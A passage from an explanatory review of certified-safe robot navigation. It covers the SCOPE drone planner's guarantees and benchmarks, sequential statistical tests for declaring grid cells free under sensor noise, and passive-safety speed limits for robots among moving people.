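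The proof first shows that planning on an unchanged map must end. There are finitely many hitpoints and viewpoints to try, and each deeper level blocks one more hitpoint.

It then shows that the drone can't keep looking forever without adding to its map. When the drone looks at a single unknown voxel, its line of sight either reaches that voxel or meets an undiscovered obstacle on the way, so at least one unknown voxel gets labeled. If a look at a whole box changes nothing, SCOPE switches to single voxels instead of repeating the look. Labeled voxels never become unknown again, so the map can change at most as many times as there are voxels.

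Finally, the lists of failures contain only options that are impossible at that moment, so they can't remove a step the drone needs. The sequence in the first assumption therefore remains available until the drone carries it out or finds another way.

The theorem depends heavily on the first assumption. In a long vertical shaft just wide enough for the drone's box, the drone can't move sideways, so it never sees the voxel directly overhead, and no sequence of observations can show that the climb is safe. SCOPE would correctly report failure. The theorem doesn't establish how common such places are in real buildings.

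The proof also gives no useful limit on time. Two rooms, each 10 m long, wide and high, contain 2 million voxels, so the proof allows for up to 2 million map changes. The guarantee applies to a planner with unlimited search time, but the real one has a time limit. When time runs out, SCOPE records the search as unfinished and doesn't add the options it was checking to its lists of failures.

A path on the certified graph keeps the drone in space it has observed to be free, even if the goal turns out to be unreachable, so the drone's safety doesn't depend on the theorem.

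### One hundred simulated tasks

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of SCOPE with three rivals. *SCOPE-search* follows the path from the search directly, in straight segments. *SCOPE-full* turns that path into a smooth trajectory that a drone can fly. The rivals apply different conditions to each movement:

- *CPA-search* uses the conditions of CPA-Planner. The drone must have seen each point on its path from far enough away to stop before reaching it.
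- *FOV-FMT\*-search* lets the drone move only in directions that its camera can see. It comes from *Multi-FOV-constrained trajectory planning for multirotor safe landing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).
- *OmniPlanner-TR* is the "target reach" mode of a planner for flying, walking and underwater robots, which Zacharia, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPlanner*, describe. It accepts a position only if a box around the robot lies entirely in known free space. If the target is far from explored space, it heads for a part of the frontier that is near both the robot and the target.

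Each of the five scenes had 20 tasks. Scenes 1A and 1B each had two rooms, one above the other, joined by a hole 3 m wide in 1A and 1.5 m wide in 1B. Scene 2 was a grid of 25 rooms with openings in the walls, so most of the flying was horizontal. Scene 3 was a building with four floors, each 10 m high, with five holes between each pair of adjacent floors and beams across the middle two floors. Scene 4 was a hall with 80 thin obstacles shaped like door frames.

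The paper counts a voxel as *risky* if the drone's path enters it while the box around it still touches unknown or occupied space. Each cell in the table lists the number of goals the planner reached, followed by the number it reached without entering a risky voxel.

| Planner | 1A: wide hole | 1B: narrow hole | 2: rooms | 3: four floors | 4: door frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE-search | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 14 | 20 / 16 | 100 / 90 |
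| SCOPE-full | 20 / 19 | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 20 / 12 | 20 / 17 | 100 / 85 |
| OmniPlanner-TR | 12 / 12 | 1 / 1 | 20 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 18 / 18 | 51 / 51 |
| FOV-FMT*-search | 13 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 4 | 51 / 11 |
| CPA-search | 19 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 20 / 1 | 11 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 79 / 1 |

CPA-search reached 79 goals, but it stayed out of risky voxels in only one of those tasks. In the four-floor building, it entered an average of 525 risky voxels per task. It got through the narrow hole nearly as often as the wide one because it didn't wait until the drone had seen the whole volume it would fly through.

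OmniPlanner-TR had the opposite problem. It reached 51 goals, all without entering a risky voxel, but it usually got stuck under a narrow hole. It searched for unexplored space near the target without identifying which space blocked the climb. It succeeded there only once, when general exploration happened to reveal enough of the opening, and its path was about 86 m long. SCOPE-search averaged 36 m in the same scene.

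FOV-FMT*-search failed at the narrow hole because its possible paths near the edge of the hole came too close to the ceiling, and those nearer the middle were too steep for the camera to see along them.

SCOPE outperformed OmniPlanner-TR only in the scenes with climbs. In the 60 tasks of those scenes (1A, 1B and 3), SCOPE-search reached 54 goals without entering a risky voxel, SCOPE-full reached 50 and OmniPlanner-TR reached 13. In the other 40 tasks, OmniPlanner-TR did slightly better, with 38 against 36 for SCOPE-search and 35 for SCOPE-full. For a drone that mostly flies level, a planner that just stays in known free space does about as well as SCOPE.

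Looking first can make the route longer. In the four-floor building, SCOPE-search flew 136 m on average and SCOPE-full 153 m. CPA-search averaged 108 m, but only over the 11 tasks it completed, which were probably the easier ones. SCOPE-search took shorter paths than OmniPlanner-TR in every scene where both reached goals, for instance 25 m against 38 m with the wide hole and 32 m against 37 m among the door frames.

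The benchmark hardly tested the recursive part of the planner, which makes an unreachable viewpoint into a temporary goal. This happened only 15 times in 200 runs of the two SCOPE versions, three of them in a single run. Most of the theorem's proof concerns this recursion, but the benchmark has no test like TwoHallway from 2019, where one view depended on another.

### How far to trust the comparison

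The safety measure comes from SCOPE's own certified graph, so it favors a planner that searches on that graph over CPA-search and FOV-FMT*-search, which never try to certify the whole volume. Their low scores show that a drone can observe its path without observing the whole volume it will fly through, but they don't show that the two planners fail at what they were designed to do. The measure isn't arbitrary, though, because some of the risky positions these planners entered were actual collisions with obstacles. The number of goals reached also doesn't depend on SCOPE's definitions.

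The measure is also slightly more lenient than B(v) ⊆ F. It leaves out *marginal* contacts, in which a path between certified voxels clips the edge or corner of an uncertified one. SCOPE-search made 30.5 of these per task in the building with four floors. Yuan and colleagues allow them because otherwise two uncertified voxels that touch diagonally could block a passage between certified ones. They say the path enters the uncertified voxel by less than 5 cm (half a voxel), which the safety margin absorbs. That is reasonable, but the drone sometimes has up to 5 cm less than its full margin.

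The researchers also wrote their own versions of all three rival methods because, they said, no public implementations were available. The paper by Zacharia and colleagues now links to public source code, in a branch named after GBPlanner 3.0, and NTNU ARL's *Planning* page describes GBPlanner 3.0 as "fully open-source". Testing the original code could show how much of OmniPlanner-TR's difficulty with holes comes from the method and how much from the researchers' reimplementation.

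OmniPlanner gives up on a target after several rounds of planning in which no path gets any closer, which is a poor rule for a drone that has to back away from a hole to look through it. It can also plan for a camera that tilts up and down, which is a more direct way to look overhead, but the benchmark used a fixed camera and so didn't test this.

CPA-search reached only 11 of 20 goals among the door frames, while Yu and colleagues reported that the original planner succeeded in 93.5% of flights through a different environment, a dense simulated forest. *SCOPE* attributes the lower score to the many obstacle edges, which kept triggering emergency replanning, and to the planner often being unable to find a new path from its current speed that used only points it had already seen. The original planner also has a second stage that adjusts the trajectory to improve the view, but the benchmark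 omitted this stage from all three rivals.

#### The ten tasks with risky voxels

SCOPE-search should never enter a risky voxel, but it did in 10 tasks, all in Scenes 3 and 4. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the simulator. In their separate test with a stationary beam, voxels along the beam's outline kept switching between occupied and free. Each switch moved the boundary of certified space by one voxel, so a position could stop being certified while the drone was using it.

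The paper also compares the flagged positions with the true positions of the obstacles. SCOPE-search always had at least 0.33 m of clearance, and OmniPlanner-TR at least 0.40 m. This is good evidence that neither planner came close to a collision. They may not have kept their full margin, though, because both distances are between the vertical margin of 0.3 m and the horizontal margin of 0.5 m, and the paper doesn't give the direction.

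If the explanation is right, observed voxels changed back in the simulator, which violated the theorem's second assumption. SCOPE still reached all 100 goals, which suggests that the planner can tolerate some of these changes even though the proof doesn't cover them.

### From the certified path to the trajectory flown

The search produces a path of straight segments with sharp corners. A drone would have to stop at each corner to follow it, so SCOPE-full passes the path to an optimizer called GCOPTER. The optimizer builds a corridor of overlapping convex regions around the path and fits a smooth, timed curve inside it.

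The guarantee weakens here because the corridor can extend slightly past the edge of certified space. The optimizer also only penalizes leaving the corridor, and the coastguard experiments showed that a penalty doesn't rule this out.

The paper proves that if the drone's center stays inside the certified region throughout the flight, its whole inflated volume stays in known free space. The path from the search meets this condition, apart from marginal contacts at corners. The smooth curve is shown to meet it only if a check after optimization finds that the whole curve lies inside the certified region. Without that check, the paper calls the result "certification-guided rather than formally certified". The check would be an execution gate, as described in the first section, placed after the last step that can change the motion.

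In the benchmark, the researchers measured how often the smooth trajectory left certified space. Scenes 1A, 1B and 2 give the clearest comparison, because SCOPE-search entered no risky voxels in any of those 60 tasks. SCOPE-full entered risky voxels in four of them, which the paper attributes to the corridors. It also entered them in 11 tasks in Scenes 3 and 4, but there the flickering voxels could also be responsible. The reported comparison with true obstacle positions covers SCOPE-search and OmniPlanner-TR but not SCOPE-full, the only version that produces a trajectory a drone could fly at speed.

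A curve that passes the check is only a plan, but the proof concerns the path the drone actually flies. If wind pushes the drone 10 cm off course, the safety margin must cover that too.

#### Passing a viewpoint without stopping

The optimizer also has to make sure that the drone observes its intended target. In the basic version, the drone stops at each viewpoint, looks and plans again. SCOPE-full can avoid many of these stops by searching for another viewpoint farther along before the drone reaches the current one, and extending the certified path to it. The planner uses this *preview* only for looks at a whole box, since seeing one particular voxel may need a more exact position.

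SCOPE lets the drone pass anywhere within a small region around the viewpoint from which the view should be just as good. It tests the corners and several other points of the region, then lets the optimizer choose where the drone passes through. If it can't build such a region, it uses a strong penalty to pull the trajectory towards the original viewpoint.

On the 20 tasks in the building with four floors, missions took an average of 218.5 seconds with preview and 276.4 seconds without it, a saving of 21%. The paper reports 27%, apparently because it divides by the shorter time instead of the longer one. Preview saved time even though it made the drone's paths about 15% longer (153.1 m against 133.6 m), because the drone no longer slowed to a stop at every viewpoint. Some of the extra distance arose when a distant viewpoint failed to show what the planner expected and the drone had to deal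 with the original hitpoint anyway. Both versions reached all 20 goals and entered similar numbers of risky voxels (3.0 per task with preview and 2.4 without).

### Four flights with a real drone

The team also flew the complete system in four places. The drone climbed between levels in a factory, flew from outdoors into a building through a low opening, crossed a cluttered room by going around and over obstacles, and climbed a narrow stairwell.

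In the first two flights, the planner changed its approach when a look revealed too little. In the factory, newly found obstacles hid part of the space the drone needed, so it switched from viewing a whole box to viewing a single unknown voxel. At the low opening, the drone flew without preview because it found no safe viewpoint on the far side. After the first look, it could see through the opening, but part of the entrance was still unknown, so it took another view before going in.

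The real drone had better sensing than the simulated one. It carried a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, mounted under its body because the researchers intend it to map excavations below it on construction sites. The drone used all the lidar data to build its map and track its own position, but used only a forward view to plan its viewpoints. According to the paper, the spaces that mattered in the first two flights were above or ahead of the drone, so the downward part of the lidar's view could not by itself show that they were safe.

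Yuan and colleagues present the flights as demonstrations, without success rates or counts of risky voxels. The demonstrations show that mapping, searching, smoothing and control can run together during a flight, but the evidence on how often the drone enters uncertified space comes only from simulation.

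## Deciding from noisy readings that a cell is free

The planners for the ground robot and the drone treat space as free once the robot has seen that it is empty. But when readings can be wrong, "certified" can only mean that the chance of a mistake is below some limit. The designer must decide whether that limit applies to one cell, one move or the whole journey.

### Adding up the risk along a path

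Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, apply the limit to a whole path. A trajectory is *ε-safe* if

> P(the swept volume meets an obstacle) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.01, the robot may follow a path only if the chance of a collision anywhere along it is at most 1%.

A path can be unsafe even if each point on it is probably free. Suppose a crate is equally likely to be in any of a corridor's 20 cells. Each cell has only a 5% chance of being occupied, but a path through all 20 is certain to hit the crate. Axelrod and colleagues therefore consider each obstacle as a whole, using an *ε-shadow*, a region that contains the entire obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε. If the path stays out of the shadow, the chance of hitting that obstacle is at most ε.

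For several obstacles, the planner adds up the risks. It can do so because of the *union bound*, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

> P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

For the 12-cell move in the first section, with two unseen cells at 5% each, the union bound gives 10%. The exact figure of 9.75% assumes the two cells are independent. The union bound holds however the events are related, and it is close to exact when they are rare and independent.

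Each obstacle can have a different share of the risk. The planner enlarges an obstacle's shadow until it touches the path, and the value of ε at that size is the obstacle's contribution to the total. An obstacle far from the path has room for a very large shadow, so it adds almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, using individual shares let the planner certify a path that it could not certify with equal shares.

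Under the paper's model of noisy obstacle faces, the only valid shadow is the whole of space when ε is below a certain value. The robot then can't certify any route until it has more information.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the journey

Wang, Newaz and colleagues (2021), in *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs With Safe-Reachability Objectives*, describe a planner that keeps the chance of being in an unsafe state below a threshold at every step. They point out that the risk over the whole plan can still exceed that threshold. In the first section, for instance, ten moves that each carried a 9.75% risk had a combined risk of 64%.

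A limit on the whole path's collision risk can fail in the same way if the robot keeps changing its path. In an example from Axelrod and colleagues, the limit is 30% and the robot's first plan passes three obstacles, with risks of 20%, 5% and 5%. After passing the first obstacle, the robot switches to a new path, where the other two have risks of 20% and 10%. Each plan is within the limit when the robot adopts it, but the chance of a collision over the whole journey is about 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44%, because the robot had already taken a 20% risk before it switched.

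The paper gives a higher figure, more than 65%, and the earlier conference version by Axelrod and colleagues gives 51%. Those figures match the total risk for a robot that takes an independent 30% risk three times and twice, respectively. All three figures are well over the limit.

A robot that changes its path as it learns is following a *policy*, a rule that chooses a path from everything the robot has observed so far. Axelrod and colleagues call a policy ε-safe if

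> P(collision, given the observations) ≤ ε for every possible sequence of observations

The risk limit, ε, must hold for every sequence of readings because the average risk can meet the limit even when a particular choice exceeds it. Suppose a robot flips a coin, then takes a path with a risk of 1.5ε on heads and 0.5ε on tails. Its average risk is ε, but half the time it knowingly takes a path that exceeds the limit. Random noise in its readings could have the same effect as the coin.

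Since it is hard to check every possible sequence, the paper also offers a stricter condition that a planner can check as it goes:

> risk already taken + risk of the remaining plan ≤ ε

In the example with three obstacles, the robot has 10% left after passing the first one. The original plan still fits, since its last two obstacles add 5% each. The new path adds 30%, so the robot may not take it.

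### Turning readings into evidence

*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) limits the risk over a whole journey for a robot that can scan again when its readings are inconclusive. The simulated robot is a disk with a radius of 0.3 m. It moves one cell at a time on a grid of 0.5 m cells, and each scan reaches up to five cells unless an obstacle blocks the view.

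A scan gives one number z for every visible cell, which averages +1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free. Each reading includes random noise with standard deviation σ, which the robot knows. The main tests use σ = 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. At σ = 1.2, one in five readings from an occupied cell falls below zero and so looks more like a reading from a free cell.

The robot keeps a running total of evidence for each cell:

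> E = 2z₁/σ² + 2z₂/σ² + … + 2zₙ/σ²

A positive total suggests that the cell is occupied, and a negative one suggests that it is free. Each term is the logarithm of a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely an occupied cell is to produce the reading as a free cell. At σ = 0.9, a reading of −1 lowers E by 2.47, because a free cell is about 12 times as likely as an occupied one to produce it. Dividing by σ² gives noisier readings less weight.

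The robot now needs to know how far E must fall before it can treat the cell as free.

#### A gambler who bets that the cell is free

Suppose the cell is actually occupied, and a gambler with 1 coin bets on each reading that it is free. Each reading multiplies the gambler's money by the number of times as likely it is from a free cell as from an occupied one. After n readings, the gambler has

> M = e^(−E)

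Most readings from an occupied cell shrink this amount, and a few misleading ones multiply it. The average multiplier is exactly 1:

> average of e^(−2z/σ²) = e^(−2/σ² + 2/σ²) = 1

The gambler therefore expects to have the same amount after the next reading as before it, whatever has happened so far. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys statistical tests built on such bets.

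*Ville's inequality* limits how lucky the gambler can be. Someone who starts with 1 coin in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c coins. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100 coins. If that happened more than 1% of the time, the gambler would finish with more than 1 coin on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In symbols, for any small number α,

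> P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The robot certifies a cell as free when M reaches 1/α, or equivalently when E falls to ln α. If the cell is occupied, the chance that the robot ever certifies it is at most α.

#### Why the robot may choose when to stop looking

An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of readings in advance. A robot that ran such a test after every reading, and moved as soon as one indicated that the cell was free, would have many chances to be wrong. If each test had a 5% error rate and the robot could keep taking readings forever, it would eventually accept every occupied cell as free. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

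Ville's inequality avoids the problem because it covers the whole sequence of readings. The 5% or 1% applies to the chance that M *ever* reaches the threshold, so it holds whenever the robot chooses to stop. The robot may also leave, look at something else and come back. But it must decide to take each reading before knowing the result, and each new reading must have the assumed distribution whatever the earlier ones were.

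However, the robot may not change the test partway through. According to *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis (2023)*, Ville's inequality allows an experimenter to stop or continue but not to alter the test or the later experiment. Korchi and Waga therefore fix α for every cell before the first scan. If the robot could raise α for a cell that had nearly passed, the bound would no longer hold.

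*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values (2026)* shows that a test can use a lower threshold if its maximum length is fixed in advance. Korchi and Waga's robot stops after 4,096 scans, so a lower threshold might let it certify cells somewhat sooner, but they use the simpler one that is valid for any number of scans.

### One error budget for 262,144 cells

Korchi and Waga set an *error budget* δ for the whole mission, which is 5% in their main tests, and divide it equally among all N cells on the map, so each cell gets a limit of δ/N. By the union bound, the chance of wrongly certifying at least one occupied cell is then at most δ.

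Many of their maps have 512 × 512 = 262,144 cells. Each cell's share of the budget is 0.05/262,144, or about 1 in 5.2 million, so the evidence must reach

> ln(262,144 / 0.05) = 15.47

on the free side. An average reading from a free cell contributes 2/σ². The table shows how many readings a free cell needs at that rate.

| Noise σ | Chance that one reading of an occupied cell falls below zero | Evidence from an average reading of a free cell | Readings needed |
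|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5% | 5.56 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 2.47 | 7 |
| 1.2 | 20% | 1.39 | 12 |

Some cells will need more readings than this and some fewer, because the readings vary.

Protecting a quarter of a million cells takes few extra readings per cell, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of N/δ. A single cell with the whole 5% budget would need evidence of 3.00, or two average readings at σ = 0.9, compared with seven when the budget is split among all the cells. Korchi and Waga also varied the budget on 108 missions, and cutting it from 10% to 1% raised the average number of scans only from 130 to 144.

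#### The check before each move

The robot's body touches five cells, the one under its center and the four next to it. A step in a straight line adds three new cells. The execution gate allows the step only if the robot has certified every new cell. Otherwise the robot scans again, and after 32 scans from the same position it gives up.

The gate assumes, as the other planners do, that the robot starts in free space. Nothing else moves, so cells the robot has already passed through are still free. The first collision can happen only in a newly entered cell, which the robot must have certified as free even though it was occupied. The probability that the robot certifies any occupied cell on the map is at most δ, so the probability of a collision is also at most δ.

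Replanning doesn't renew the budget, because each cell keeps its initial share. This prevents the problem in the example with three obstacles.

The bound still differs from the policy safety of Axelrod and colleagues, who ask how likely it is, given the observations, that an obstacle is in the way. Korchi and Waga instead treat the obstacles as fixed and ask how likely the readings are to mislead the robot. Their method therefore doesn't need an estimate of how common obstacles are, but the 5% is an average over all the readings the robot might get. If the readings in a particular run have already led the robot to certify an occupied cell on its route, a collision may be almost certain.

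If the assumptions hold, the real risk should be far below 5%, because only occupied cells that the robot scans can cause a false certificate. If a mission's scans reach 1,000 occupied cells, the bound on their combined risk is about 0.02%.

### Results on public maps

The first test used 18 maps from MovingAI, a public collection for testing path planners. The maps included rooms, mazes and levels from the video game *Dragon Age: Origins*. Six routes on each map, each run at three noise levels, gave 324 missions. A second test had 216 missions on 12 new maps, all mazes or game levels.

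Korchi and Waga compared the gate with rules that take a fixed number of scans at every position. They also tested a *posterior gate*, which releases a move when the estimated probabilities that each new cell is occupied add up to less than a set threshold. The *spatial gate* is a version of the sequential gate that divides the error budget unequally.

| Rule | First test: arrived / collided | Scans per mission | Second test: arrived / collided | Scans per mission |
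|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan per position | 296 / 28 | 51 | 154 / 58 | 62 |
| Two scans | 320 / 4 | 108 | 194 / 16 | 156 |
| Four scans | 324 / 0 | 224 | 208 / 2 | 333 |
| Eight scans | 324 / 0 | 433 | 207 / 0 | 712 |
| Posterior gate | 315 / 9 | 55 | 182 / 27 | 81 |
| Sequential gate | 324 / 0 | 123 | 208 / 0 | 188 |
| Spatial gate | not tested | not tested | 206 / 0 | 167 |

In the first test, the sequential gate matched the four-scan rule's record with 45% fewer scans. The two robots differed slightly in how strongly they avoided risky-looking cells when choosing a route. When this setting was the same for both, the sequential gate still used 43% to 44% fewer scans.

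The gate saved more scans when the readings were less noisy. With equal route settings, it used 71% fewer scans than the four-scan rule at σ = 0.6 and 14% fewer at σ = 1.2. That rule always takes four scans, whereas the gate's number rises as the readings get less clear. The gate averaged about two scans per move because the robot sees most cells from several positions before reaching them.

If the 324 missions had been independent, completing them without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about 0.9% at 95% confidence. A robot with that rate would complete them all without a collision about 5% of the time. The missions shared 18 maps, so they weren't independent, and the evidence is weaker than that. The four-scan rule also had no collisions in the first test, but then had two in 216 missions on the new maps.

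The posterior gate had the problem that Wang and colleagues describe, because its threshold applied to each move separately. It also rarely triggered a second scan, averaging about one scan per move in the first test. Collisions occurred in 9 missions in that test and in 27 of 216 on the new maps.

#### Spending more of the budget near the route

Dividing the budget equally gives most of it to cells the robot will never approach. The spatial gate gives more to cells near the rectangle that has the start and goal at opposite corners. In two missions that Korchi and Waga examined, each cell near the start and goal got more than 100 times the equal share, which lowered its threshold from 15.47 to about 10.7. At σ = 1.2, a free cell there needs 8 average readings instead of 12. Cells far from the rectangle keep about a tenth of the equal share, so their threshold rises to almost 17.8.

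The spatial gate reduced scans by another 12%, but the robot finished two fewer missions. In both, it wandered through a maze until it reached the limit of 512 moves. With the original gate, it had finished the same missions in 118 and 53 moves. The paper doesn't establish why the routes went wrong. One plausible reason is that the way through a maze may lead far outside the favored rectangle. The spatial gate also needed more computing time per mission, 40 milliseconds compared with 27.

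### When the noise is too strong to finish

Korchi and Waga then ran two harder tests of 54 missions each. In one, they raised the noise to σ = 1.5 but kept the readings independent and gave the robot the correct noise level, so the guarantee still applies here. With the gate, the robot had no collisions but finished only 40 missions. In the other 14, it took 32 scans from one position and still couldn't certify its next move.

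At this noise level, about 18 average readings are enough to certify a free cell. But readings vary so much that a free cell can remain uncertified even after 32. If the robot had to certify a cell entirely from one position, the chance of failing to certify a free cell after 32 readings would be up to about 4%. A mission passes through many cells, and one such failure is enough to stop it.

With the four-scan rule, all 54 missions finished without a collision and used fewer scans. In this test, the gate's extra caution kept 14 missions from finishing, with no visible benefit. But a true collision rate of up to about 5% could still produce 54 missions without a collision, so the test can't show whether the four-scan rule was as safe as the gate.

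The gate limits the chance of a collision but doesn't ensure that the robot reaches its goal. The planner of Wang and colleagues requires the robot to reach its goal with a probability above one threshold, while keeping the chance of being in an unsafe state below another at each step. A robot that never leaves its starting point would therefore fail. If the sensor is too poor for the robot to meet both requirements, the problem becomes apparent during planning.

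### Errors that repeat

In the other hard test, part of each cell's error stayed the same every time the robot scanned that cell. With the gate, the robot finished none of the 54 missions. It ran out of scans at one position in 52 and couldn't find a route in the other two. With the four-scan rule, it finished 30 missions, collided in 7, couldn't find a route in 14 and ran out of time in 3.

Repeated readings help with random noise because high and low errors tend to cancel out. A persistent error has nothing to cancel it. A reading then has three parts:

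> z = true value (+1 or −1) + fixed error for this cell + new random error

Suppose σ = 1.2 and half of the variance comes from the fixed part. Each part then has a standard deviation of about 0.85. Averaging 100 readings reduces the random part to 0.085 but leaves the fixed part at 0.85.

In this example, about 12% of free cells have a fixed error above +1, so their readings are positive on average. The longer the robot looks at such a cell, the more evidence it collects that the cell is occupied. In ten straight moves the robot enters 30 new cells, and the chance that none of them has such an error is about 2%, so a robot that must certify every cell will get stuck almost everywhere.

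The same error can make an occupied cell look free. If the fixed error is −1.5, the readings from an occupied cell average −0.5. The evidence then falls by about 0.7 per reading, and the robot certifies the cell after about 23 readings. More scans add to the false evidence that the cell is free. In terms of the bet, the game favors the gambler, so Ville's inequality no longer limits how much the gambler can win.

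The gate had no collisions in the biased test, but this isn't evidence that its guarantee still held, because its missions averaged only 77 scans, and in nearly all of them the robot took the last 32 from the position where it gave up. With the four-scan rule, the robot got further because it didn't need a certificate for every cell, but it collided in 13% of its missions.

The assumption that failed here is common in robot mapping. *Confidence-rich grid mapping (2020)* explains that most methods estimate each cell separately and assume a measurement depends on that cell alone, which it calls incorrect. The union bound doesn't require independence, so the gate can tolerate correlated errors between neighboring cells, but not a sensor error that repeats every time the same cell is measured.

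In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) try to allow for repeated mistakes. Their robot uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to recognize hazards such as an area closed off by traffic cones. In a test on 100 images, the model they chose identified unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time. The model would miss a hazard in all of three looks only 0.3% of the time if its misses were independent, but 15% of the time if it always missed the same hazards.

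One method reserves a third of the total risk allowance for places where the model fails however many observations the robot makes. Everywhere else, it assumes a cautious detection rate and uses Ville's inequality to calculate how many observations the robot needs. With a total allowance of 10%, this guarantees that at least 90% of journeys will be safe.

In simulation, the robot avoided the hazard in 28 of 30 tasks designed to lead it into one. A real four-legged robot did so in 13 of 15. That is slightly below 90%, but 15 tasks are too few to show that the guarantee failed. The guarantee also depends on a large enough reserve, so somebody has to estimate how often the model will encounter a hazard it can't recognize. Conformal calibration, which some software agents use to set thresholds from past errors, similarly relies on new cases resembling old ones.

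Korchi and Waga leave it to future work to find rules that account for persistent bias. More scans from the same sensor can't correct an error that every scan repeats. A different kind of sensor, such as the rear bumper that Goretkin and colleagues proposed for backing into an unseen hallway, can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first sensor.

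## Robots that need distance to stop, among people who move

The planners described so far assume that space stays free once the robot has seen it, and most also assume that the robot can stop at any point. Neither assumption holds for a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, because somebody may step onto floor that was empty when the camera last saw it, and the robot is too heavy to stop at once.

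The affected set therefore has to include the robot's *stopping distance*. If a robot travels at 3 m/s and its brakes slow it by 3 m/s every second, it needs 1.5 m to stop. It will cross that stretch of floor whatever command it gets next, so every command's affected set includes at least that stretch.

The certified set, meanwhile, shrinks as time passes. Suppose nobody moves faster than a speed V. A spot that is d meters from the nearest place where a person could be is then certain to stay free for d/V seconds. "Could be" covers unseen space as well as the people in view. At V = 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, floor 3.2 m from a blind corner has a certificate that expires after 2 seconds, unless the robot looks again. The rule becomes:

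> A(t) ⊆ K(t) at every moment t until the robot has stopped

A(t) is the space that the robot's body fills at time t if it carries out its next command and then brakes. K(t) is the space that nobody could have entered by time t.

### Collisions that the robot can no longer avoid

An *inevitable collision state* is one in which a collision will eventually happen whatever the robot does. A state here includes the robot's speed as well as its position. Suppose a robot travels at 5 m/s along a corridor too narrow to turn in, with a wall 4 m ahead. With the same brakes it needs 5²/(2 × 3) = 4.2 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

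A robot that never entered such a state would never collide. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) explains why no robot with a limited view can promise this among moving objects whose plans it doesn't know. To be certain, the robot has to allow for every motion a person could make. The places a person could have reached form a disc that grows at speed V. Every unseen point needs a growing disc too, because somebody could be standing there.

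The discs eventually cover the whole floor. No place is then certain to be free, so no motion is certain to avoid a collision forever. Every state counts as an inevitable collision state, and the concept no longer helps the robot choose between states. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by assuming that the robot is several times as fast as everything around it, or that objects first appear beyond a certain distance. Bouraine and colleagues argue that these conditions rarely hold in the real world.

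They settle for a weaker guarantee, called *passive safety*, that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. The robot must therefore always have at least one braking maneuver that avoids a collision until it stops. A state with no such maneuver is called a *braking inevitable collision state*. The guarantee is possible because the robot only has to look ahead until it stops, and the discs don't have time to cover everything by then.

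One of their simulations shows the difference between the two kinds of state. A robot is on a line between a fixed object and a large one moving towards it. The robot will be crushed whatever it does, so it starts in an inevitable collision state. But it has room to brake, so it isn't in a braking inevitable collision state. It slowed down, reversed, ran out of room and stopped, and was at rest when the moving object hit it 7 seconds after the start.

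#### Keeping a way to stop

The robot in that simulation used a navigation program called PassAvoid, which always has a braking maneuver ready that it has already checked. At each time step it does the following:

1. Try a set of possible commands for the next step.
2. Keep those that are collision-free under the worst-case discs and leave the robot with another safe braking maneuver afterwards.
3. Add the first piece of the braking maneuver that it checked earlier. This command is always allowed.
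4. Choose any command from the resulting list.

The list is never empty, because the old maneuver was already certified as a fallback for the worst that anyone could do. A robot at rest is passively safe by definition, so one that starts at rest stays passively safe at every later step.

Two shortcuts make the check fast enough to run on a laptop. PassAvoid ignores everything beyond the edge of the robot's view, because anything hidden has to cross that edge before it can reach the robot. It also tries only a few braking maneuvers, nine in the larger tests. An untried maneuver might have worked when all of those fail, so this shortcut can make the robot reject a safe action, but it can't make the robot accept an unsafe one.

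In the larger tests, 22 objects moved at up to 15 m/s without reacting to the robot or to one another. Over several runs, the robot was at rest in every collision. The paper doesn't report how many collisions occurred, and it says PassAvoid can get into collisions that a planner that looked further ahead would have avoided.

### How fast a robot may go with a 5 m view

Passive safety turns into a speed limit. Let τ be the robot's reaction time, b its braking and D the distance to the nearest place where a person could be. If the person walks straight at the robot, the robot must satisfy

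> vτ + v²/(2b) + V(τ + v/b) ≤ D

The first term is the distance the robot covers before its brakes act, and the second is its braking distance. The third is how far the person walks before the robot stops.

The table gives the highest speed that satisfies the condition in three situations, for a robot that sees 5 m ahead, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s². Distances are in meters.

| Situation | Top speed | Robot reacting | Robot braking | Person walking | Total | Available |
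|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 4.9 m/s | 0.2 × 4.9 = 0.98 | 4.9²/6 = 4.00 | 0 | 4.98 | 5 |
| Person approaches at 1.6 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.70 | 3.5²/6 = 2.04 | 1.6 × (0.2 + 3.5/3) = 2.19 | 4.93 | 5 |
| Hidden doorway 1.5 m ahead | 1.25 m/s | 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 | 1.25²/6 = 0.26 | 1.6 × (0.2 + 1.25/3) = 0.99 | 1.50 | 1.5 |

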